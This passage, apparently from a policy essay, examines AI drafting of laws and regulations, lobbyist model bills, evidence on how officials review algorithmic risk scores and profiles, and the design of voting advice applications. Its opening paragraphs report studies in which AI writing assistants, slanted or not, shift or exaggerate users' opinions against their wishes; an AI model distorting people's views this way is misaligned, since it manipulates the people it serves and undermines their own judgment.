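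These experiments are limited evidence about public office. The researchers deliberately slanted the assistants, the participants had nothing at stake, and nobody yet knows whether the shifts last for months. Chatbots that try to persuade voters raise a different problem, since their users know they are in an argument. A judge who has the case file and must give reasons may resist an assistant's influence better than someone paid a few dollars to write about social media. However, a judge uses the same tool hundreds of times, and the experiments tested only a session or two.

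The AI assistants in Röttger and colleagues' study had no deliberate slant, but they still made writers' opinions look more extreme, which most of the writers said they did not want. Instructing the assistants to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the effect. Training a separate model to pick the least distorting draft did reduce it, but writers were less willing to accept the drafts it picked. A supplier that competes on how much customers like its drafts therefore has little reason to make this correction unless a buyer or a law requires it.

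## Laws written by staff, lobbyists and AI

Legislators have voted on other people's drafts for generations, so legislatures are a useful example of what happens when the person with formal authority isn't the author. Under the *Morgan* rulings, an official who decides a case has to consider the evidence, but American courts do not ask whether members of Congress read a bill before voting for it. The rules reserve the seat and the vote for humans but allow any person or AI to write the text.

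### Who writes a bill in Congress

Members of Congress write very little of the legislation they vote on. Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, asked 137 congressional staff who draft legislation, from both parties and both chambers, 171 questions each. The respondents said that staff who work for a member or a committee settle the policy, sometimes as no more than a list of bullet points. Lawyers in the nonpartisan Offices of Legislative Counsel, who usually know less about the subject, then turn the policy into statutory language. Committee staff write a report that explains the bill. Members mostly take part at a general level, although some respondents said that members argue over particular words when a committee meets to amend a bill.

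On some committees, including the Senate Finance Committee, members vote on a plain-language description of a bill, not on its legal text. The full chamber votes on the text, but other members often follow the committee's lead, so a clause can become law without any elected person having read it. One staffer said that even the best members read only summaries.

Nourse and Schacter found much the same in an earlier study of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and they counted lobbyists among those who write bills. According to *The Origins of Legislation*, the executive often drafts bills too, so the officials who will carry out a law help write it.

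The staff in Gluck and Bressman's survey did not think they had taken power from anyone. "Everything staff does members approve, and everything members say is written by staff," one explained. Others pointed out that staff who disagree with their member don't keep their jobs. People tend to describe themselves as loyal, so this testimony isn't fully reliable, but a member who can fire an aide at will does have a lot of control over what the aide writes.

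Loyal staff can still be wrong about what voters want. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked senior congressional staff to estimate opinion among their member's constituents and compared the answers with polling. The staff were systematically wrong on questions including raising the minimum wage and repealing the Affordable Care Act. Those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had more skewed impressions. So a member who asks an aide for a bill that the district would like may get one that suits the people the aide talks to, even if the aide was trying to follow instructions.

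### Bills from outside

Sometimes the outside group also supplies the text. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required banks to move some of their riskier derivatives trading out of the units whose deposits the government insures. Lobbyists for Citigroup offered lawmakers wording that would undo much of the rule, and 70 of the 85 lines in the bill the House passed in October 2013 reflected it. According to NHPR's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill* (2013), lawmakers copied two paragraphs almost word for word, making two words plural.

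Daniel Kildee, a Democrat from Michigan, voted for the bill in committee but against it on the House floor. He said nobody had told him before the committee vote that Citigroup had drafted so much of it.

The bill had little chance in the Senate, but the idea came back a year later as a provision in a $1.1 trillion spending bill. American Banker's *Battle Over Swaps Repeal Continues as TRIA Extension Falters* describes the provision as "written by Citigroup". The president signed the spending bill on 16 December 2014, according to Senator Warren's office (2015). By then every member could know who had written the provision, but they had to vote on the whole bill, and rejecting it risked a government shutdown. In the setter model's terms, the reversion point was so bad that knowing who wrote the provision did little to help its opponents.

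State legislators routinely copy "model bills", which companies, industry groups and think tanks write for them to introduce. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, a two-year investigation of the practice. It used an algorithm to compare known models with nearly a million bills introduced in Congress and all 50 states over eight years. At least 10,000 bills, about 1% of those examined, were copied almost entirely from models, and more than 2,100 of these became law. The true share must be higher, because the algorithm missed models that legislators had reworded.

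In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared bills with nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a single business lobbying group, looking for shared concepts as well as shared language. They estimated that legislators derived 10,370 bills from the proposals between 1995 and 2013, including 1,573 that passed.

Some model bills are harmless or useful. One set made it easier for members of the military to vote, and a legislator would gain nothing by rewording it. Model bills are more worrying when their sponsors don't know what they do. The Asbestos Transparency Act, introduced in at least 32 states and enacted in 12, sounds like a consumer measure, but it requires people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, to seek money from a compensation trust before they can sue a company. That can take months, and many patients die within a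 year of diagnosis. A lawyer who promoted the bill around the country said, accurately, that it affects only the timing of claims, but the delay may mean that a dying patient never gets to sue.

Reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of model bills. Half knew that they had sponsored one. Another 20 said either that they didn't know where their bill came from or that they had written at least part of it. The country's most frequent sponsor of model bills, Thomas Murt of Pennsylvania, was stunned to learn that he had sponsored 72. He was the main sponsor of only one, and had co-sponsored the rest based on short memos that included neither the bill's text nor its author. The bills came from both conservative and liberal groups. After reading more about them, he said he would reconsider his support for two.

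### Whether legislators still decide

The lobbyist Nick Allard gave NHPR the standard defence of letting others draft laws, which is that the elected member still decides what to use. He said it doesn't matter whether a member found the wording in a lobbyist's draft or on the back of a cereal box, because the member who proposes it has to make the case for it and take responsibility. Members also choose what to ask for, bargain over the wording, amend it and face the voters.

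If legislators are firmly in charge, their time and staffing should make little difference to how much outside text they use. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014) allows a partial test of this. It studies the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which companies and mostly Republican state legislators produce model bills together. The paper compares an internal ALEC scorecard, which listed 231 laws that states had based on its models in 1995, with a survey of state legislators from the same year.

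Time and staff made a large difference to how much legislators relied on ALEC's model bills. His model predicts that a state would enact about 14 ALEC bills if its legislators spent the least time on policy, compared with campaigning and casework, and about two if they spent the most. Among 1,236 individual legislators in ten states, ALEC model bills made up about 17% of the bills sponsored by those with no committee leadership posts and about 7% for those with three or more. Committee leaders usually have more staff and know their subject better.

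Ideology mattered even more. The predicted share of ALEC bills was 22 percentage points higher for the most conservative legislator than for the most liberal. This supports Allard, since it suggests that members mostly borrow from people they agree with. But the effect of leadership posts also depended on ideology. For the most conservative legislators, the predicted share was 35% with no leadership posts and 10% with three or more, while for the most liberal ones the posts made no detectable difference. We would expect this from Aghion and Tirole's model, because a superior has the least reason to check a subordinate who seems to want the same things.

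The study covers one year and shows correlations, so it cannot show that better-staffed legislators would have written different laws. Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges this and also quotes legislators. One Oregon representative, whose staff were his wife, working half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week, called ALEC "a great resource". Patrick Hope, a Virginia Democrat, explained why even fellow progressives sometimes introduced its bills: "we don't have the staff, we don't know what we don't know".

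Allard's defence therefore holds up fairly well for a law's aims but much less well for its details. Legislators with time and staff do read and amend drafts, and sometimes reject them. Colorado's legislature rejected the asbestos bill twice, after one member questioned its promoter about the technical language. When members lack time, the drafter fills in whatever they didn't specify. Voters can't easily correct this because lobbyists don't have to disclose the drafts they hand over, though Kildee was able to change his vote because somebody leaked one.

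### Laws and rules drafted by AI

AI drafting has so far followed the same pattern. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stops the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Councillor Ramiro Rosário revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. He had submitted the text unchanged and hidden its origin from his 35 colleagues, because he thought they would refuse to put it to a vote if they knew. Rosário chose the aim, the ordinance was short enough to read in a few minutes, and his colleagues could have amended any of it, so it is hard to see what the residents lost. The concealment is more troubling because it worked, as it had for Citigroup in committee.

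The United Arab Emirates has gone much further. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to help write laws, link them to court rulings and public services, track their effects and suggest amendments. The government expected to make laws up to 70% faster. A system that suggests which laws need changing has some control over the agenda before anybody asks it for a draft. The defence that elected members set the aims and amend the text is also weak there, because only half the members of the Federal National Council are elected and the council only advises on legislation.

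In the United States, ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its general counsel had told staff they wanted rules that were "good enough". Some of these rules govern the safety of aircraft and pipelines. Unlike Congress, a federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, respond to significant public comments and defend its reasoning if someone sues. A court can strike down a regulation because the agency's explanation makes no sense, but it can't strike down a statute because Congress explained it badly or not at all. These requirements are a weaker check on the agency if it also uses AI to sort the comments and write the replies.

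The House approved its first chamber-wide AI policy in 2024 and began giving staff Microsoft's Copilot in 2025. Members of Congress may be slower to adopt AI than their aides. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) report in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* that critics say politicians cannot grasp how fast AI is changing if they never use it.

Staff and outside groups now send the House Office of Legislative Counsel bills that they have drafted with Claude and ChatGPT, Politico reported. Four staffers involved in drafting told Politico that AI use was becoming routine in the House. Someone who has advised the office said that it spends more time fixing AI-drafted bills than it would take to write them from scratch. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises the reporting, which drew on eight current and former officials who have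 worked in or with the office.

In the 2023–2024 Congress, the office prepared 30,494 bills, almost three times as many as members introduced. It has 78 attorneys, 59% more than three Congresses earlier, but their average experience has fallen by 22%, and most have served less than ten years.

The complaint comes from one anonymous adviser, and nobody has published timings. It may also soon be out of date, because a staffer who pastes in a chatbot's first answer is not getting the best work current AI can do on a difficult task. Drafting a federal bill means fitting new words into thousands of existing provisions under strict conventions. Better drafts would reduce the office's workload, but they would also remove the errors that now make an experienced lawyer check the text line by line.

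### Where the comparison with lobbyists breaks down

AI could make legislators more independent. ALEC appeals to members who have no one else to ask. In a 1981 fundraising letter for the group, a Virginia legislator wrote that nobody could read more than 1,600 bills in a five-week session. An AI can now summarise all of them in an afternoon, and it could have shown the Colorado sponsor of the asbestos bill that his transparency measure would delay patients' lawsuits. If Hertel-Fernandez is right that legislators copy bills because they lack time and staff, AI analysis should reduce copying. But lobbyists have the same tools, and he told the reporters on the 2019 investigation that ALEC also offers lasting personal relationships, which a chatbot does not replace.

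AI's speed is a less reassuring difference. Lawyers used to need days to write a lobbyist's draft, which somewhat limited how many a group could send. With AI, the number of drafts can grow much faster than the time members and their lawyers have to read them. Members could have AI read the drafts too, but then AI would also write the summaries they rely on, and members of the Senate Finance Committee vote on the summary itself.

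AI also makes outside authorship harder to detect. The 2019 investigation worked because legislators were too busy to reword what they copied. Anyone can now ask an AI for 50 versions of a model bill, each in the style of a different state's code, with no long passage in common. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's method, which also looks for shared concepts, would do better, but it needs a collection of the original model bills for comparison, and theirs came from a leak.

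The same asbestos bill appeared in 32 states because somebody had sent it there. If legislators in 32 states asked the same AI model for a bill on tenants' deposits, they might get the same definitions, deadlines and omissions without anybody having lobbied for them. Uniformity isn't always bad. American states have deliberately copied uniform laws on commercial matters for more than a century, so that a contract means the same thing on both sides of a border. But committees of lawyers argued over those texts in the open before any state adopted them. It is not yet clear how uniform AI-drafted statutes are, though the models in Röttger and colleagues' study of opinion writing mostly erred in the same direction.

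A committee can call a lobbyist to testify, and a member can ask an aide why a clause is there. An AI can also answer such questions, but its answer is new text that may not match whatever led the model to produce the clause. It also has no information about the negotiations unless somebody provides it. Nearly all of Gluck and Bressman's respondents said that the need for consensus leads to ambiguity in statutes, and some described repeating themselves on purpose to satisfy an interested group. A model asked to tidy up the draft could remove vagueness that both sides had agreed to accept, which an aide who sat through the negotiations would know to keep.

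Judges disagree about whether the way a law was drafted should affect how they read it. Some consult committee reports for evidence of what Congress meant, and a report that AI wrote and no member read would be poor evidence. Others look only at the text that passed. Manning (2015) concludes that Gluck and Bressman's survey, though illuminating, does not overcome the old doubts about whether a legislature has an intention for judges to find. A judge who shares those doubts has little reason to care whether a lawyer, a bank or a chatbot chose the wording.

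Legislatures are only starting to make rules about their own use of AI. In December 2024, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, issued non-binding guidelines that stress human oversight. A New York bill would require lawmakers to say whether AI wrote a speech (Fanning, *Did AI write that speech?*, 2026). A California lawmaker wants to stop the use of AI to write the state's laws (NSPR, *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write*, 2026).

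A ban on AI drafting would be hard to enforce, because nobody can reliably tell from a finished bill how it was written, and the members with the fewest staff would lose the most by obeying. A disclosure rule is more practical, but its value depends on what members have to disclose. Kildee changed his vote because he could tell from Citigroup's name whose interests the text served. He would have learned much less from the name of an AI model, since a tenants' union and a bank can use the same one. The name of whoever wrote the model's instructions would have been more useful to him.

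## What happens when officials review machine recommendations

Europe's data protection authorities count a human review as real only if the reviewer has the power to change the machine's result. Researchers have measured how often officials in job centres and criminal courts use that power. Polish job-centre counsellors almost never changed the result, while American judges have rejected some kinds of recommendations more often than they accepted them. Some of these studies also show whether the officials' changes improved the decisions, and often they did not.

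### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs, while people in profile III could get almost none. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered answers to 16 questions, and the program took another eight answers from its records. It then used a fixed formula, much simpler than AI, to give points for each answer and assign a profile based on the total. The counsellor could then change the result.

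*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites 2015 ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the profile in just 0.58% of cases. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts the share below 4%. About half the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so they knew how. A high opinion of the program doesn't explain the low rate either. In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of staff called it useless for their everyday work.

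Agreeing with the program was easier than disagreeing. A counsellor who disagreed had to type a justification, and the software displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded every change. The ministry could check those changes. Counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014. In 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. Counsellors didn't have time to reject the program's result, which had become the reversion point in the setter model.

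But the override rate understates how much the counsellors influenced the results. The ministry advised them to hide the list of permitted answers, so they decided which box a spoken answer belonged in. The list of obstacles to finding work left out homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people when she thought their only problem was having no address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. The unemployed person could not see which boxes the counsellor had ticked and had no right of appeal. The counsellors had some authority over the outcome, but a court that looked only at the overrides would conclude that they had none.

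The low override rate also doesn't show that the profiles were right. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found internal documents showing that the ministry tuned the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, partly for economic reasons. The ministry never estimated anyone's actual chances of finding work. It later changed the target to 70% in profile II and 15% in each of the others, and expected this to change the results of more than a tenth of the unemployed. A counsellor who checked one file at a time, however carefully, could not have noticed that the formula was tuned to meet these targets.

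### Judges with risk scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began giving judges risk scores for people being sentenced for nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation to keep the person out of prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff with those just above it, because the two groups should otherwise be similar. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it for fewer than half of the people it covered.

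The state had hoped to lock up fewer low-risk people, but the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

Part of the explanation is that the judges had other aims. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the rise would have been about 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who spares a 19-year-old because of their age may have judged the risk correctly, and whether the override is a mistake depends on what we think sentencing is for. But racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because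 judges used their discretion to treat high-scoring white defendants more leniently than black defendants with the same score.

Randomised trials give firmer evidence of how a score affects decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first to test AI risk assessments on judges in real cases. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age and criminal record, which comes with a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. A judge saw the assessment in a randomly chosen half of cases.

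When a judge requires bail, nobody finds out how the defendant would have behaved without it, so nobody can count all of the judge's mistakes. But if randomisation has made the two halves of the cases alike, researchers can still estimate the *difference* in mistakes between them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. Judges agreed with the recommendation about 70% of the time when they had not seen it and about 75% when they had, but seeing it did not make their decisions measurably more accurate.

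Following the recommendations automatically would have been worse, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who didn't need it. The language model Llama 3 did the same when the researchers asked it to decide from the same facts. That result is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, since Llama 3 dates from 2024 and had only a short list of facts. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment in a court with a current model, which would give reasons for its recommendation that a judge could examine or be misled by.

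In a larger trial in Utah, judges were harsher than the assessment. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases that judges decided from paperwork, without a hearing. Its figures imply that judges who had not seen the assessment required cash bail from about 80% of the people it would have released without bail, compared with about 72% for judges who had seen it. Whether this is an improvement depends on how one weighs demanding bail from someone harmless against releasing someone who commits a crime. The more weight Imai and colleagues gave to the harm of unnecessary bail, the better the assisted decisions looked.

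### Whether overrides improve decisions

A high override rate shows that judges are not rubber-stamping an algorithm's recommendations, but their overrides may still make outcomes worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this on bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They rejected about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

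A judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court or get arrested again, even if she chooses them well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could use the records of more lenient judges to estimate how the people she detained would have behaved if released.

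On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The better and weaker judges had similar years of experience and overrode the algorithm at similar rates, for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The most important difference seems to have been how the judges used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for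 a serious violent crime while on release.

This finding is compatible with the Wisconsin trial, where the recommendations alone did worse than the judges, because the two studies measured different things. In Wisconsin the assessment recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges who had not seen it required bail in about 25%. An assessment that recommends bail that often will recommend it for many harmless people, even if its score ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate fixed. An algorithm can therefore rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still give worse advice, because the people who configured it chose a bad threshold. Choosing the threshold is a policy decision, as it was in Poland, and individual reviewers are badly placed to correct it.

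The finding also depends on that city's bail law, which tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The same test would be unfair to Virginia's sentencing judges, who may legitimately consider other factors.

### Why some officials defer and others override

Lack of time does not fully explain why the Polish counsellors deferred. Bail hearings tended to last less than five minutes, and the judges usually decided beforehand, yet they still rejected almost one recommendation in five. The judges were used to making the final decision and could override a recommendation for any reason, whereas the counsellors had to justify every change to a ministry that monitored them for overrides.

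Blame also affects how officials respond to recommendations. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations had this effect even when the predictions of risk stayed the same, so the judges cannot just have been learning who was dangerous. Albright suggests that judges face less blame for a mistake because they can point to the recommendation if the defendant reoffends.

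Virginia's experience with sex offenders fits this explanation. The score could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range, yet average sentences fell. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. A low score may have made leniency less risky for them. Elections can make judges harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

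Psychologists would add automation bias, in which people let an automated aid replace their own checks. In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some students an automated aid that occasionally failed to flag a problem. These students missed about four in ten of the unflagged problems, even though the problems showed on their instruments. Students without an aid caught nearly all of the same problems.

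Many of the Polish staff thought the program useless, so automation bias is not a natural explanation for the figures. People can follow a machine they don't trust when disagreeing with it is tiring or risky. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that researchers have focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected the policies, workplaces, professional norms and software that shape what staff can do. If she is right, the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias addresses only part of the problem, because it would not have helped a counsellor who had four minutes and a green warning on the screen.

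### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a machine decides whether people qualify for a benefit, and gets it wrong with probability *p*. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong results, but also overturns a share *f* of the right ones. The error rate after review is *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, where the first term is the errors the reviewer missed and the second is the errors the reviewer added. Review reduces errors only if *pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*.

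Take a reviewer who catches half of the machine's errors and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct results. This is what happens in 1,000 cases:

| | Machine wrong 20% of the time | Machine wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 200 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 40 | 49 |
| Errors after review | 140 | 59 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but reduces the poor machine's errors and nearly triples the good one's. A reviewer who catches half of the errors reduces the total only if *f*, the share of correct results they wrongly change, is below 0.125 with the poor machine and below about 0.01 with the good one, and few people are that careful.

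The condition means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. An office can therefore test its reviewers by checking a sample of their overrides, without knowing how accurate the machine is overall. This works only if someone can later establish the right answer, as with a benefit claim that depends on income.

Some errors are also worse than others. If wrongly refusing the benefit is five times as bad as wrongly granting it, and reviewers see only refusals, each wrongful refusal they correct offsets five wrongful grants they add. With the better machine's figures, their 10 corrections would offset 50 wrongful grants, one more than the 49 they add. This is a good argument for reviewing only the decisions that could do serious harm.

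In practice *d* and *f* will change as the machine improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who has found nothing wrong for a week may stop looking. A reviewer who rarely overrides the machine will add few errors but can't correct many. If the Polish program put one person in ten in the wrong profile, changing 0.58% of results could have corrected at most about 6% of its errors.

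A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to produce gains where people were better than the AI, and losses where the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, looked more promising.

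A likely reason is that someone who is worse than the machine at a task is also worse at telling when the machine is wrong. The experiments varied a lot, and most used systems much weaker than today's. But as AI improves, machines will more often outperform the people reviewing their recommendations, which is likely to make this problem worse. Better AI also weakens the argument that a human is needed to correct errors, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expected.

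Unlike the average judge, the best tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm, because they had relevant information that it lacked. Reviewers will have less of that advantage over an AI that reads the whole file, though someone who has met the claimant may still know something that was never written down.

### How reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer also has to stay skilled enough to catch errors. The best-known evidence that this is difficult comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

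The doctors were experienced, and the drop came within months. However, the study was observational, so a change in the patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The study also concerned a visual skill that doctors use many times a day, which may fade faster than a judge's understanding of the law.

If a reviewer's ability to catch errors fell by the same proportion, about a fifth, *d* would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. With a machine that is wrong 20% of the time, the highest tolerable *f* would fall from 0.125 to 0.1. This seemingly small loss applies to people who learned the work before the machine arrived. Someone who starts a career by approving a machine's results may never acquire the skill.

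Officials who review a machine's recommendations need to keep the skills the machine makes unnecessary for others, because a reviewer is useful only if they can judge a case without it. Losing a skill is reasonable when a machine does the job and nobody is there to check it, and few of us regret being slow at long division. Reliance on a machine doesn't always grow. Virginia's judges used their risk score less over time, but they had reason to think it gave them little useful information, and they would probably have found a better score harder to ignore.

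### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. He examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies require of them, which much of the evidence above supports. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency that could not defend letting an algorithm decide something can adopt the algorithm anyway by giving an official the final say. The agency's leaders and the software's vendor then get the benefits, while the official takes the blame for mistakes.

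Green worries about reasoning like that in Wisconsin's *Loomis* ruling, where the court accepted risk scores in sentencing on the understanding that judges would not let them determine the outcome. He would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives could then review the plan.

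Poland's experience supports him on the whole. Counsellors could change individual results, but thousands of their reviews did not fix the formula. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, examined the system as a whole, campaigned against it and persuaded the Human Rights Commissioner to take it to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the tribunal ruled against the system on procedural grounds, because parliament's law had not specified what personal data it could use. The government scrapped the system the following year.

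Yet the challenge took years, and people needed help finding work in the meantime. A counsellor could help one of them the same day by changing a profile. Virginia's judges likewise shielded many young defendants from recommendations that counted their age against them, without waiting for the state to revise the score. Green makes a strong case that a reviewer isn't sufficient protection, but a weaker case against having one. The value of review also depends heavily on whether an office measures its reviewers' performance, for instance by adding test cases with known errors to their work, and limits how many files each handles.

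The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude had minutes to work out what was wrong. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about pilot error.

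The death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving car in Arizona in 2018, supports the argument but also shows its limits. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which was testing the car, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators faulted Uber's safety culture, and also found that the driver had been looking at her phone and would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. She had some control, so it was fair to hold her partly responsible. It is much harder to see why she alone should have faced a criminal charge, when Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a machine that usually worked.

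Elish's argument applies best to people with little control over how they work, such as a counsellor with 234 clients or a doctor who signs an insurer's denials in bulk. Senior officials often escape sanction, as Judge Wingate did. The clerk he mentioned in his letter may have been closer to a crumple zone.

Defenders of human oversight can answer that the law can hold more than one party responsible. It could hold a reviewer responsible for errors that someone with the same file and the same few minutes should have caught, and the agency for the rest. The SCHUFA ruling is already a partial step in this direction, because it treats the company that produces a decisive score as a decision-maker.

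## Voting advice applications, AI proxies and the human vote

Voters never have to justify their choice, unlike the Polish job-centre counsellors who had to type a justification when they rejected the program's result. Election officials check that a voter is an eligible citizen on the register, but the secret ballot keeps them from examining the voter's choice. A vote decided by a coin toss is as valid as one cast after reading every manifesto. The rules therefore strictly limit who can vote but don't govern how voters decide. Millions of people already use software to help them choose, and some researchers would let it vote for them.

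### How a voting advice application works

A voting advice application is an online questionnaire that compares a voter's opinions with the positions of parties or candidates. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) traces these tools back to the 1980s and counts more than 80 countries that have had at least one. Germans used one of them, the Wahl-O-Mat, about 26 million times during the 2025 federal election, though some people take the test more than once.

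Most of the tools work in roughly the same way.

1. The designers write a long list of policy statements, such as "High pensions should be taxed more", and cut it to 30 or so. They look for statements that matter politically, cover a range of issues and divide the parties.
2. The parties give their own answers, or experts work them out from party documents. In some countries the parties can also veto a statement or negotiate its wording.
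3. The voter responds to the same statements and can often mark some as more important.
4. The program calculates the distance between the voter's answers and each party's, and lists the nearest party first.

The last step requires a formula. Trechsel of the University of Lucerne, in a comparison of three popular European tools, describes two common ones. City-block (or Manhattan) distance adds up the gaps between the voter's answers and the party's. Euclidean distance squares each gap, adds the squares and takes the square root, so a large gap counts for more. Here is a voter who answers four statements on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree):

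| | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the tax on fuel | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Build more prisons | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ban smoking in bars | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Lower the pension age | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| City-block distance | | 4 | 3 |
| Euclidean distance | | 2 | 3 |

Party A is one step away from the voter on all four statements. Party B agrees exactly with the voter on three but is three steps away on smoking. The city-block formula ranks B first, while the Euclidean formula ranks A first. If the voter gives smoking double weight, the city-block formula also ranks A first, because A's total distance is 5 and B's is 6.

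Both formulas are valid, but they differ in whether they treat one large disagreement as worse than several small ones. That is a political question, and the tool usually doesn't let the voter answer it. In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema recalculated matches from the answers of real users of the Dutch tool StemWijzer and found that the advice depends strongly on which of these methods the designers choose.

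### Choosing the statements

The choice of statements also affects which party a voting advice application recommends. In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) used the 50 statements that political scientists had shortlisted for a Belgian tool in 2007, along with the answers of 1,000 randomly chosen Belgians to all of them. They drew 500,000 random sets of 36 statements, the number in the real tool, and worked out which party each set would recommend to each person. Depending on the set, the Christian democratic alliance was the top match for 5% to 32% of people, and the liberals for 0.3% to 23%.

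Those are the extremes of half a million draws. The Christian democrats averaged 16%, and about two-thirds of the sets gave them between 12% and 20%. A designer is very unlikely to reach either extreme by accident, but a dishonest one could aim for it and would be hard to catch, because all 50 statements had passed the usual tests of relevance and balance.

This is a mild form of agenda control, and voters can protect themselves by taking a second test, though that may only confuse them. Walgrave and colleagues cite a study of the 2006 Dutch election in which only 43% of people who used both StemWijzer and its rival Kieskompas got the same advice from each.

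### Effects on turnout and vote choice

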